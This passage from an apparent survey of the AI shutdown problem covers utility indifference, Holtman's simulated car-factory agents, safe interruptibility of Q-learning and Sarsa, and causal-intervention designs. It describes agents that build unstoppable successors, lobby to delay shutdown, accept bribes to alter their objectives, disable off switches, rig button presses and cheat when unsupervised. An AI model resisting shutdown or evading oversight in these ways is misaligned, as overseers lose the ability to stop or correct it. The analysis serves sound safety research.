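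The agent can judge the future by today's offset. Suppose the building agent calculates an offset of 5 on Monday, and on Tuesday it wins the contract that doubles every figure for U_N. On Tuesday it recalculates the offset as 15, values plain work at 20 and discouraging a press at 18, and works plainly. By Monday's offset, however, plain work on Tuesday is worth 0.7 · 20 + 0.3 · 10 = 17, while discouraging a press is worth 0.95 · 18 + 0.05 · 10 = 17.6. The agent's preferences are therefore inconsistent over time, and on Monday it has a reason to stop itself from recalculating on Tuesday.

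Alternatively, the agent can take the recalculations into account from the start. It then foresees that if it damages its ability to shut down, the offset will rise to compensate. It therefore behaves as though U_N were its whole utility function, and if it can modify itself, it will not keep its shutdown code.

This second case repeats Theorem 6 over many steps. It also suggests a possible repair, which is to calculate the subtracted term so that the agent's own tampering cannot lower it.

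### How much to spend on the switch

A compensated agent gives up nothing to keep the switch working, which is clearly too little, but the right amount is hard to name. Under the benchmark that weights each side by its probability, the building agent should be willing to give up as much as 0.3 · 5/0.7, or about 2.1 units of U_N, to keep the stop command. That limit depends on the scale of U_S, and would be about 21 with a shutdown payoff of 50. It also depends on how likely the agent thinks a press is. If the agent has already reassured its operators and brought the probability down to 0.05, the limit is only 0.26. An agent could therefore lower the amount it should give up for the switch by making presses less likely.

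An unlimited budget also fails, because no amount of testing makes it certain that a successor will obey. Suppose the machinery has a 1 in 100 chance of ignoring the stop command, and each inspection halves that chance. An agent that puts the switch above everything else always gains from one more inspection, so it never starts on the building.

The simulation study *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* gives two further examples of how an agent would behave if it suffered a very large fixed penalty when its reward function changed. It would put great effort into protecting itself from unlikely hazards such as giant meteorites. It would also be easy to blackmail. With a penalty of 10,000 and a value of 2 per car, it would hand over two cars to anyone who threatened to alter its reward function, if it thought the threat had more than a 1 in 2,500 chance of being carried out.

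Some later designs accept a strict ranking anyway. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks preserving access to the switch above doing the task. Others penalise the agent for creating agents that nobody can correct.

### Putting the objective inside the world

Koen Holtman wrote *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* in 2019 to close the gap that Soares and colleagues had left. He attributes part of their negative result to their model, which puts the utility function outside the world. Nothing can damage it there, so the agent has no reason to protect it.

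Holtman's agent stores its reward function inside the world. A world state has two parts: the function r held in the agent's computing core, and everything else, x. The agent judges the future by the function it holds now, but it foresees how a changed function would alter its later behaviour. To write this down, let

V(j; r, x) = the discounted reward, as scored by j, that an agent holding r will collect from x onwards

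The agent chooses the action that maximizes the expected value of the immediate reward plus γ · V(r; s, y), where s is the function the agent will hold at the next step, y is the rest of the world at that step, and γ is the discount on future rewards.

The combined reward function, R, equals R_N before a press and R_S after it. These are the step-by-step versions of U_N and U_S. At the moment of the press, R also pays a single balancing term:

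f(x) = V(R_N; R_N, x) − V(R_S; R_S, x)

As with the earlier compensation term, the agent maximises R_S after a press, and what it collects cancels the subtracted term:

V(R; R, x) = V(R_S; R_S, x) + f(x) = V(R_N; R_N, x)

Up to this point the construction is ordinary utility indifference.

The difference appears when the agent considers tampering with its own core. Suppose it could replace R with R*, which contains an altered shutdown function, R_S*, that leads to different behaviour after a press. The agent judges this plan by its present function, R, and the balancing term in R still refers to an agent with the original R_S:

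V(R; R*, x) = V(R_S; R_S*, x) + V(R_N; R_N, x) − V(R_S; R_S, x)

An agent that follows R_S* scores lower on R_S than an agent that follows R_S. The terms for R_S therefore no longer cancel, and the plan is worth less than leaving R alone. As long as there is some chance of a press, the agent prefers to keep its shutdown function intact. The proof compares two actions that are otherwise equivalent and assumes that the altered agent would still work as a corrigible agent for its altered function.

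This answers the minus-sign argument for one kind of damage. The subtracted term describes a hypothetical agent whose core is undamaged, so damage to the real core does not lower it. Damage to anything outside the core does lower it, because the hypothetical agent would have to work in the same damaged world. The contrast is easy to see on the building site. Suppose the agent can gain 0.1 in U_N either by deleting its own shutdown function or by leaving the stop command out of the machinery:

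| Plan | U_N if nobody presses | U_S obtained after a press | Balancing term | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work plainly | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Delete its own shutdown function | 10.1 | 0 | 5.1 | 8.6 |
| Leave the stop command out of the machinery | 10.1 | 0 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

The agent would now delete its own shutdown function only if doing so gained it more than 1.5 in U_N, which is the benchmark's expected loss (a 0.3 probability of losing 5). But it still builds machinery that ignores the button, so Theorem 6 still applies to successors outside the core. Holtman's criticism of the earlier model is right about the agent's own code but does not apply to the example that Soares and colleagues used.

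### The car factory

Holtman developed the proofs alongside a simulator that computes the best possible behaviour in a small world. The agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. A petrol car is worth 2 before the button press and −2 after it, and an electric car is always worth 1. At each step the agent can make ten cars, or make nine petrol cars and lobby people to press the button earlier or later. If it does not lobby, they press it after the sixth step.

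Without a balancing term, the agent lobbied to delay the switch press whenever it had any lobbying power, and at the highest levels of that power people never pressed the switch. With the term, the agent never lobbied, and it made petrol cars for six steps and then electric cars.

Holtman then let the agent change the value of a petrol car in its own shutdown function, R_S, at step 3 without losing any production. If the new value was 0.5, the agent was indifferent, since electric cars would still be the better choice after a press. If the new value was 1, 1.5 or 2, the agent refused the change, which would have affected its behaviour after a press.

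In another run, the agent with the balancing term let its equipment fail. The machinery for electric cars would break down at step 10 unless the agent gave up one car at step 3 to prevent it. The agent did not give up the car, so after the press it made electric cars for three steps and then stood idle. The agent without a balancing term did give up the car, because it took the period after the press into account.

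Holtman's remedy is an extra penalty in R_N:

g = −10,000 if V(R_S; R_S, x) < τ, and 0 otherwise

The penalty applies whenever an agent with the shutdown function could no longer earn at least τ in the current world. In the simulations, with τ set to 5, the agent now paid for the repair. The penalty also fixed a problem with successors. When the agent could add a second assembly line under a separate controller, the balancing term alone left it indifferent between a controller that obeyed stop signals and an equally expensive one that did not. Adding the penalty made it choose the obedient controller. Holtman also tried giving the agent only 90 per cent of the balancing term. That agent chose the obedient controller too, but spent two steps lobbying to have the switch pressed later.

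On the building site, a threshold τ of 3 would make the successor that ignores the button score far worse than plain work. But the designers must choose τ in advance, on the scale of U_S, which utility indifference had made unnecessary. The agent also ignores any loss that leaves U_S above the threshold. If a plan left one crane running and reduced U_S from 5 to 4, the agent would accept it for any gain in U_N. Below the threshold, the penalty is so large that the problem of spending too much returns.

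R_S must also cover what the successor does. Holtman considers a second line that makes only petrol engines. R_S counts finished cars, so it gives none of these agents a reason to make sure the engine line can be stopped. Holtman expects capable agents to avoid unstoppable successors anyway, because their subgoals change and they will want to redirect whatever they build. This seems plausible when the agent expects to need the successor for something else. That incentive gives less protection when the task is settled and leaving out the stop command saves money.

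### What the proofs assume

The proofs require a world in which the agent can always find a best action that leaves its reward function untouched. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* describes two invented animals that break this condition. The Unstoppable Weasel gets into the computing core and chews the wiring, and no design survives it. The Bribal Cat offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes its balancing term. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, then lobbied to delay the press of the switch. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. The agent thus resists bribes to change its core only up to a finite limit, which designers can raise, subject to the objections about meteorites and blackmail.

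R_N must also contain no separate reason to press or disable the button. In the simulator, the agent left the button alone when pressing or disabling it reduced the step's production by 1 per cent, but took either action when doing so raised production by 1 per cent. The incentive to protect the core therefore does not extend to a physical button. Holtman suggests moving the switch into the core. A control centre would regularly send the agent a signed message permitting it to keep using R_N, and the agent would treat a missing message as a button press. The code that checks the messages would be part of the core, which the agent protects. To defeat the switch, the agent would have to crack the encryption or steal the key, and operators can make both very difficult.

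A more surprising assumption is that nothing in the outside world can detect which reward function the core holds. Holtman noticed it was needed when a proof failed without it. Suppose the agent builds a device that inspects the core and wrecks electric car production if it finds only R_S there. The real agent's core holds R, so the device never goes off. It goes off only in the calculation of V(R_S; R_S, x), where it lowers the subtracted term and so raises the compensation. In the simulator, the agent built the device when it could, and lobbied for an earlier press to collect the compensation sooner. This is the minus-sign problem again, in a form that harms only a hypothetical agent. An improved balancing term removes the problem by calculating both values for an agent whose core still holds R but which acts on R_N or R_S.

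### Objections to the claim of success

Holtman concluded that the agent meets all five requirements of Soares and colleagues, plus a sixth about maintaining the equipment it needs after someone presses the switch. The conclusion about successor agents relies partly on the agent's tendency to keep them controllable, which Holtman expects but does not prove.

In an online discussion, one critic replied that the balancing term is essentially the old one and gives the agent no incentive to preserve the shutdown mechanism. That objection holds for equipment, successors and the physical button, but the balancing term does give the agent an incentive to preserve its own reward function. The critic also argued that the penalty g upsets the balance, so the agent would want to press its own button. This is mistaken because Holtman puts g inside R_N, so it enters both the reward before a press and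 the first term of f, and the balance holds.

Another critic objected to using the word "corrigible" for an agent that satisfies a list of formal properties, and doubted that anyone knows how to reliably pick out events such as button presses in an agent's model of the world. Holtman answered that existing systems routinely handle simple input signals, and that the proofs were never meant to guarantee safety outside their stated conditions. The critic granted the point about existing systems, but asked how an agent that receives only such a signal would tell a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it. This is a fair question, but it applies to every construction that refers to a button press, not just this one.

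Holtman's work secures the part of the updatability condition that concerns the agent's own objective. The agent protects its shutdown function and balancing term, and designers can adjust how much it gives up to do so. The penalty adds a minimum level of readiness in whatever R_S measures. Other successors and the physical switch depend on engineering outside the agent.

### Updating the objective again and again

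A shutdown button allows one change. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, replaces it with an input terminal through which people can upload a new objective as often as they like. A permanent "container" reward function refers to whichever "payload" reward function people uploaded last. If the new payload is i and the previous one was p, the container adds

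V_p(x) − V_i(x)

where each value is what an agent that kept that payload forever could expect. This brings the second and third changes of objective within reach of the proofs. It also eases the problem of writing a perfect U_S in advance, since people can upload detailed stopping instructions when they need them.

Holtman proved that the agent always takes the action it would take if its current payload were never going to change. It is also provably indifferent to who or what controls the terminal's future signals, provided these signals affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. Holtman also built a version that learns how its world works from experience, and proved that it has the same indifference from the moment it is switched on.

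The first property makes the agent neglect whatever a later payload will need. Holtman calls this bureaucratic blindness, and compares the agent to civil servants who go on granting solar panel subsidies under a failing policy until the day it ends. If the agent's current payload rewards petrol cars, it skips the maintenance that its electric car equipment needs. The remedy extends the earlier penalty to a whole list of possible future payloads:

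R_PF = R_P + Σ_i C_i(V_i(x))

R_P is the payload for petrol cars, V_i(x) is what the agent could still achieve if people switched it to payload i, and C_i turns a low V_i(x) into a penalty. These penalties lead the agent to keep its equipment flexible enough for every objective on the list. People can revise the list through the terminal, but the agent prepares only for objectives that somebody has thought to include.

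A second factory world in the sequel weakens the earlier claim of success. In this world, people who upload the payload for electric cars but see the agent keep making petrol cars conclude that something is broken. After three such steps, they attack the factory and disable its petrol car equipment. The real agent obeys the upload, so this never happens. But V_p describes an agent that ignores the upload, and people would attack that agent's factory. The compensation is therefore lower than what the real agent would earn if the upload came later, so the agent has a reason to delay it. In the simulator, the agent lobbied when each act of lobbying could delay the upload by between 0.4 and 0.8 of a time step, although both proved properties still held.

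A reader made the same point about robots in the online discussion of *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*. If people use a terminal and nothing happens, they will try to fix the robot. A robot that plans as if the terminal does nothing therefore has an incentive to keep people away from the terminal.

At a lobbying power of 1 or more, the unwanted lobbying disappeared. Holtman finds it encouraging that the safeguard works better for more powerful agents. The simulated futures suggest a less comforting explanation, which is that the real agent doesn't lobby because the hypothetical agent in its calculation could have lobbied successfully. A strong enough lobbyist could hold off the attack for most or all of the factory's life, so the hypothetical agent loses little and the compensation is nearly complete.

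The agent might also take the terminal apart for spare parts, since it is indifferent to the signals but not to the hardware. Holtman expects the flexibility penalty to encourage successors that the agent can easily stop or redirect, but regards proofs about successors as largely an open problem. Models with many agents acting in the same world are complicated, and in some competitive situations an agent can win by creating a successor that nobody can stop.

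## Agents that plan as if the switch will never happen

The compensated agent leaves out the stop command because, until it sees whether the button has been pressed, it plans as though nobody will press it. This is Theorem 5 of Soares and colleagues. The agent chooses its first action exactly like a maximiser of U_N that believes nobody will press the button. If nobody does, it chooses its second action like a maximiser of U_N too.

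The proof is short. By Theorem 4, the agent values a first action a_1 at v_N(a_1), the expected value of U_N if nobody presses. Now take an agent that cares only about U_N and is certain that nobody will press. It gives a probability of zero to every observation that includes a press, and scales up the other probabilities so that they add up to one:

p(o | no press; a_1) = p(o; a_1) / (1 − q(a_1))

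If it uses these probabilities to calculate the expected value of U_N, it gets v_N(a_1) again. The two agents therefore agree on the value of every first action and choose the same one. If there is no press, the combined function U is U_N, so their second actions match as well. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, derive the same rule in a more flexible model of shutdown. They note that such an agent may have no reason to make sure people give it the right instruction.

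The scaling step causes a problem because the compensated agent treats the absence of a press as evidence, and its own actions can affect what that absence is evidence of. An agent that instead imagined a cut wire between the button and itself would keep its other beliefs unchanged.

### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss. U_N is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and the agent cannot influence the coin. The agent can watch, or it can build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. To fill in the example, suppose the operators also press the button with probability 0.2, however the coin lands, and U_S is always 5 after a press.

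| Coin and button | Probability if the agent watches | Probability if it builds the arm | U_N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, no press | 0.4 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Heads, press | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Tails, no press | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, press | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The agent looks only at the rows without a press:

Watching: (0.4 · 10 + 0.4 · 0) / 0.8 = 5

Building the arm: (0.4 · 10 + 0 · 0) / 0.4 = 10

So the agent builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, but tails now always comes with a press, so the agent leaves tails out of its calculation.

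The extra value comes from the compensation term f = v_N − v_S, which is 0 for watching and 5 for building the arm. Because f is a single amount for each first action, the agent receives it after tails as well as after heads. With the arm in place, tails leads to a press, and the agent gets 5 from U_S plus 5 in compensation, which is as good as heads. Measured by U_N alone, the coin is worth 5 on average under either plan. The arm's only real effect is to raise the probability of shutdown from 0.2 to 0.6.

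The agent would give up almost 5 units of U_N to build the arm, and this incentive grows as good outcomes become less likely. If an outcome worth W has probability p, and the alternative is worth nothing, then arranging for the button to be pressed in every other case raises the agent's valuation from p · W to W. For example, an agent with savings worth 10 could spend them all on a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of a prize worth 20, and arrange for the button to be pressed unless the ticket wins. It would value this plan at 20, although it would almost certainly lose its savings and be switched off.

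The same reasoning gives the agent a motive to prevent presses. If somebody else has built an arm that presses the button on heads, the button can stay unpressed only on tails, and the agent values the situation at 0. Removing the arm raises the value to 5. Soares and colleagues point out that people can have the same effect as this arm. If the operators would shut the agent down after something that U_N counts as very good news, the agent has a reason to change the operators. An agent that cannot reach its own button might also commit itself to destructive behaviour after bad news, so that the operators press the button.

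### How one error breaks two conditions

Theorem 4 seemed to rule this out, since it implies that the agent will not give up any U_N to change the probability of a press. But the theorem compares values of v_N, and the agent can raise v_N itself by choosing when presses happen. On the building site, suppose plain work is worth 14 on firm ground and 6 on soft ground, with equal probability, for an average of 10. For 1 unit of U_N, the agent can reassure the operators if the ground is firm and alarm them if it is soft. The overall probability of a press stays at 0.3, but every press now comes on soft ground. The agent values this plan at

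(0.5 · 13 + 0.2 · 5) / 0.7 ≈ 10.7

and prefers it to plain work. The agent therefore meets the basic form of the no-incentive condition and fails the strong form, which requires indifference to a press given each piece of other news. Blanket provocation did not tempt it at the same price.

Thorstad's defence of agents that encourage their own shutdown does not excuse the arm, because switching the agent off does nothing to improve tails.

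The agent fails the accurate-belief condition for the same reason. Its evidence supports a probability of 0.5 for heads under both plans, but it ranks the plans as if the arm made heads certain. Judged by U_N, it acts as if planning to press the button after bad news could prevent the bad news.

Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which Gallow sums up in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* as the advice to give yourself good news about the world. An act can be a sign of something good without helping to cause it. Lewis (1988) objects in *Causal decision theory* that in such cases the theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news".

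The compensated agent only partly resembles an ordinary evidential decision theorist. An evidential decision theorist who cared about U_N would not build the arm, because building it is no evidence of heads. The compensated agent goes wrong because it also conditions on the button not being pressed. It does not yet know whether the button will be pressed, and by building the arm it can make an unpressed button evidence of heads. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix this, but they leave the details open.

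Armstrong's 2015 version, in which a random process very rarely blocks the signal, avoids the coin trick. After a signal, that agent counts only the cases where the process blocks it. If the agent builds the arm, tails brings a signal, and U_N is still 0 when the process blocks that signal, so the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. This works as long as the agent cannot influence the random process. But the agent still makes terrible bets. If the process blocks one signal in a million and the operators are about to send the signal, the agent would bet everything it owns, at even odds, that the signal will be blocked. Soares and colleagues made this criticism of Armstrong's version.

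### Disbelief on purpose

Armstrong and O'Rourke also put the effect to deliberate use. They define effective disbelief as making an agent behave as if an event Z will never happen. Its designers leave its beliefs alone and replace its reward function R with

R' = c if Z happens, and R if it does not

where c is any constant. They explain the idea with a coin. An agent convinced that the coin never lands heads would bet on tails at any odds. So would an agent that receives the same reward c whenever the coin lands heads, because in that case it does not matter how the bet turned out.

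Their Theorem 13 makes this exact. Let P(Z) be the probability of Z, and let V(π) be what the agent expects from R under a policy π if Z does not happen. The policy is then worth

c · P(Z) + (1 − P(Z)) · V(π)

Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event Z unriggable if no policy can change P(Z). In that case, the agent ranks policies by V(π), just as it would if it thought Z impossible. If the agent can influence Z, the theorem no longer applies, and c gives the agent the same motives to make Z more or less likely as a fixed payoff for shutdown would. A compensation term removes those motives, but the agent can still choose which outcomes coincide with Z.

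The robot that hands out wristbands and later serves drinks shows how disbelief can help. When it simply added up its rewards, it gave everyone a wristband so that it could serve more drinks. Let Z be the event that no human checks a given guest, which happens 99 times in 100. A random draw decides who gets checked, so the robot cannot influence Z. If the robot earns nothing when Z happens, it plans as if a human checks every guest. The human would correct any mistake before the bar opens, so a mistake could bring the robot only a fine. The robot therefore gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough, as it did with the corrective reward.

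A similar method works for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle whose reward depends on its predictions coming true can gain by wording an answer so that people make it come true. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes the reward

R' = I_E · R

where I_E is 1 if the system hides the answer from people and 0 if it does not. An automated process scores the hidden answers. The oracle earns nothing when people read its answer, so it gives the answer that would be right if nobody did. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains why the incentive to influence the actual world vanishes: the actual world no longer affects the reward. In the variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the hiding takes place only in the model that the oracle uses for planning.

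In both cases the designers can let chance decide whether the event happens. They cannot do this with a shutdown button, because the button is useful only if people press it in response to what the agent does, and so the agent can influence whether they press it.

### Why interruptions bias one learner and not another

Some learning systems plan as if they will never be interrupted, without any change to their rewards. Carey and Everitt class this as a variant of utility indifference for sequences of decisions. The basic theory comes from Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), which gives the example of a warehouse robot. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for going outside and carrying a box in. On half of its trips it rains, and a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. The operators want it to keep preferring the trips. If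 it learns to treat the interruptions as part of the job, a trip is worth only 0.5 on average, and it will stay indoors. A more capable robot might learn to disable its shutdown button.

Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the long-term reward for taking action a in state s. Suppose the agent takes a in s, earns r and arrives in state s'. Q-learning then makes the update

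Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s', a')]

where the maximum runs over all the actions a' available in s'. As before, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount on future rewards. Sarsa waits to see which action, b, actually comes next, and makes the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · Q(s', b)]

Suppose each trip or sorting job is complete in itself and γ = 0.9. Once the robot is outside, carrying a box in is worth 1 and standing still is worth 0. Q-learning uses the higher of these values, so its estimate for going outside settles at 0.9. When a person forces the robot to stand still, Q-learning learns that standing still earns nothing, which is true and does not affect the maximum. Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot actually takes, which is 1 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, so its estimate settles at 0.45. Sorting is worth 0.6, so the Q-learner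 goes outside and the Sarsa learner stays indoors.

### What Orseau and Armstrong proved

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. A rule determines when to interrupt, and a separate interruption policy chooses the actions while the interruption lasts. The learner treats those actions as if it had chosen them itself. The interruption takes effect with a probability of at most θ_t at step t, because an agent that people always interrupted in the same place might never learn what happens beyond it. This limit is part of the agent and governs how reliably it gives way after somebody presses the button, not how often people press it.

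An agent is safely interruptible if, for any interruption rule and any interruption policy, some sequence θ_t that rises towards 1 lets it learn the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Orseau and Armstrong proved four main results:

- Q-learning is safely interruptible, given a finite environment in which every state remains reachable, bounded rewards, suitable learning rates and enough exploration.
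- Sarsa is not.
- Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses an action drawn from its own policy in place of the one it was forced to take.
- A version of an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment is also safely interruptible, in a weaker sense that concerns its average performance over time.

The proof about Sarsa uses an environment with two states and a discount of 0.5. The agent can stay in the first state and earn 0.9 at every step, for a discounted total of 1.8, or move to the second state and earn 1 at every step, for a total of 2 without interruptions. An interruption in the second state forces it to take an action that earns nothing. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa learns these lower values and stays in the first state, where nobody interrupts it, so it never behaves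 as it would without interruptions.

The guarantees concern the long run, and in the meantime the agent can still ignore some interruptions. For the idealised agent, the proof sets θ_t at 1 − 1/log(t + 1). With natural logarithms, the agent would still ignore an attempted interruption about 7 per cent of the time after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong ask whether θ_t could rise faster. They also leave open the case of scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown every night at 2 a.m. The agent should not resist these, but it should get its work into a safe state beforehand. An agent that learns to plan as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to do this, so the updatability problem arises here too.

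### Learners whose actions people override

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the theory from interruptions to any rule that replaces the action a learner selects. The rule can even depend on the learner's whole policy, for example when a supervisor simulates the learner before letting it act. They proved that Q-learning still converges to the behaviour that would be best if there were no overrides. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest observed reward instead take full account of overrides. Orseau and Armstrong had been unsure whether these methods could easily be made safe, and this result shows that they are not safe as they stand.

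Langlois and Everitt showed that a method's response to overrides is not determined by whether it learns about the policy it is following, as Sarsa does, or about a different one, as Q-learning does. Researchers had suspected that it was, but two versions of Sarsa respond differently. "Virtual" Sarsa updates with an action drawn from its own policy and ignores overrides. "Empirical" Sarsa updates with the action that occurred, so it steers away from states where it expects an override, but it ignores any override of its present action.

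Four learners trained in three small environments. In the first, the learner could disable an off switch that might otherwise stop it. In the second, it could drink whisky, which earned a small reward but made many of its later actions random. In the third, it chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, and could exploit a flaw in the reward either way. If it chose the real task, a supervisor first simulated its policy and forced it to abort if it exploited the flaw in that simulation.

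| Learner | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky | With the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses the real task, cheats and gets caught |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Chooses the real task, cheats and gets caught |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation and cheats there |
| Evolution strategies (a policy-search method) | Yes | No | Behaves well in simulation, then cheats in the real task |

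As the whisky example shows, a learner that ignores overrides also ignores damage that makes its actions unreliable. Even so, Langlois and Everitt argue that the learners that get caught may be preferable, because they expose the flaw in the reward to the supervisor. This seems right for training, where getting caught does little harm.

Engineers still use the model. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a study of drones, treats it as the closest formal match for a controller briefly taking over the steering.

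### Agents that can foresee the interruption

The behavior of the two designs that left the off switch alone depends on which action the training system records. If it records the action the robot carried out, an override is treated as the robot's own choice, and Q-learning ignores it. Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can instead record the action the learner selected, before anyone changed it. Q-learning then treats the override as part of the environment's response and learns to take account of it. With such records, the whisky drinker would learn to stay sober. By the same reasoning, a robot would learn to avoid its off switch.

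An agent that models its own interruption does not depend on the training records. It can predict, without ever having been interrupted, that a person will press a button and its motors will stop if it goes outside in the rain. If it plans with that prediction, it values a trip at 0.5 and sorting at 0.6, whatever update rule its designers used to train it. It also has a reason to disable the button, if it can do so with little effort.

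The utility indifference page on Arbital, an online reference site, similarly objects that Q-learning cannot represent an interruption and that designers can easily make Sarsa ignore one, but that a general intelligence is unlikely to have this limitation. The page adds that Orseau and Armstrong considered only agents that do not reflect on themselves or modify their own code. Their results therefore address the no-incentive condition but not the agent's motive to preserve its switch.

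Orseau and Armstrong's idealised agent plans ahead with a detailed model of its environment and is still safely interruptible. It isn't a counterexample, though, because its model leaves out the machine that chooses its actions and anyone who can take control of that machine. The model predicts what the agent will observe after each action, and an interruption appears in it as one of those actions. The agent plans on the assumption that its future actions will be the best ones available. An agent with a fuller model could plan this way only by disregarding what it knew, and would then fail the accurate-belief condition.

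Current guidance on AI agents assumes that they may understand the switch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "interruptibility" to mean that operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls. Because a capable agent may resist shutdown to preserve its goals, the document advises developers to build these controls outside the agent's reasoning loop, with system-level privileges. This protects the switch but does not remove the agent's motive to interfere with it.

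## Cutting the switch's probability out of the agent's calculation

An agent that plans as if nobody will press the switch ignores whatever would happen after a press. Its designers could give both cases a fixed weight instead:

value of a_1 = w · E[U_N | no press; a_1] + (1 − w) · E[U_S | press; a_1]

The weight w stays the same whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by changing the overall probability of a press. U_S now counts before a press as well as after it, so the agent also has a reason to build successors that obey the button. But the rule is flawed because the agent can still influence the two expectations.

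### Fixed weights and the asteroid

The Arbital page on utility indifference gives an example in which an asteroid has a 99 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, which would be a disaster under U_N. The agent always gives a weight of 0.25 to the case where the button is pressed and 0.75 to the case where it isn't. It takes control of the button and commits itself to pressing it if the asteroid hits and leaving it alone otherwise. The asteroid then hits only in the pressed case, so the agent acts as if its plan had cut the chance of a strike from 99 per cent to 25 per cent. It could also buy a lottery ticket, commit itself to pressing the button unless the ticket wins, and act as if it had a 75 per cent chance of winning.

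This is managing the news again. In the earlier coin example, the agent would value the arm at 0.75 · 10 + 0.25 · 5 = 8.75, and watching at 5. The fixed weights do prevent a different mistake. With the plain combination of U_N and U_S, an agent that saw the asteroid coming might try to get itself shut down because a strike lowers U_S less than U_N.

### Looking for a stable action

Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 are also arbitrary. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor looked for weights that matched the agent's real beliefs. In the simplest version of their idea, the agent treats the probability of a press as fixed at some value q and finds the best action for that value. The action is stable if taking it leads to a press with probability q.

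A stable action may not exist. Suppose both functions count an asteroid strike as equally bad, and q starts at 0.1. Pressing the button only if the asteroid hits seems to reduce the chance of a strike to 10 per cent. But the asteroid is 99 per cent likely to hit, so this plan makes a press 99 per cent likely. When q is updated to 0.99, pressing only if the asteroid misses looks better, because it seems to reduce the chance of a strike to 1 per cent. That plan makes a press just 1 per cent likely, so the first plan looks best again, and the agent can switch between the two forever.

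The version that Olah and Taylor actually proposed replaces ordinary conditional probabilities with causal interventions, an idea from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal model gives each variable a rule that determines its value from its direct causes and chance. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* uses the example of a game in which a player throws a green die and a red die and adds up the numbers. Anyone who learns that the score is 12 can infer that both dice show 6. But if a prankster writes 12 on the scoreboard without looking, the green die still shows 6 only one time in six:

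P(green = 6 | score = 12) = 1

P(green = 6 | do(score = 12)) = 1/6

The do-operator stands for the prankster. Calculating with do(score = 12) means replacing the rule for the score with the constant 12 and leaving every other rule alone. This changes the score's effects but not its causes.

With a button, do(no press) replaces the rule "the button goes down if something pushes it" with "the button stays up". The asteroid still has a 99 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, even if the agent has built a machine that presses the button when the asteroid hits, so tying the button to the asteroid no longer seems to achieve anything.

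### A mixture that scores nothing

In Olah and Taylor (2016), *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, the agent chooses a probability distribution over actions. Let d be the distribution it really uses, and let d' be an alternative. The agent evaluates the alternative by

v_d(d') = Σ_b P(b | do(d)) · E[U | do(d'), do(b)]

where b is the state of the button. The real distribution d determines how likely each state is, and the alternative d' determines everything else. The distribution d is stable if no alternative scores higher than d itself.

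Olah and Taylor test the rule in a game with four actions. The agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes if nobody presses the button, and a score for shutting down if somebody does.

| Action | What happens to the button | Utility with the button up | Utility with the button down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Stays up | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Goes down | 0 | 5 |
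| Make 10 paperclips | People press it | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | Stays up | 9 | 0 |

No single action is stable. Destroying the button keeps it up, but with the button up the agent would do better to make 10 paperclips. Making 10 paperclips leads people to press the button, and with the button down the agent would do better to shut down at once. Shutting down at once leaves the button up, and then the agent would have done better to make paperclips.

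But a stable mixture always exists. Olah and Taylor derive this from Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which also guarantees equilibria in game theory. In this game, the agent shuts down half the time and makes 10 paperclips the other half. The button goes down half the time, so both actions seem to be worth 5.

The mixture removes the agent's motive to destroy or press the button, but it performs poorly. When the agent shuts down, nobody has pressed the button, so it scores 0. When it makes paperclips, people press the button, so it also scores 0. The agent calculates an expected score of 5 because it treats the button as independent of its action, although each action determines whether people press it.

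A longer version of the game has ten steps, and people press the button once the agent has made eight paperclips. In the online discussion, a reader worked out that with probability 5/9 the agent should keep making paperclips until it sees a press, and with probability 4/9 it should shut down at the start. By the agent's calculation, this policy is worth about 5.6, but it actually earns about 1.1.

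The weights could also come from a preset policy that the agent does not optimise, as *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* proposes. One reply was that the preset policy may tell the agent little about its real situation. If that policy acts at random and people would never press the button in response, the real agent is sure that nobody will press it and makes no effort to check. The agent could update its weights as evidence comes in, but then it might want to rewrite itself. Its current calculation treats the button as independent of its weights, so it may prefer a successor that keeps the current weights forever.

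### A die that moves the button

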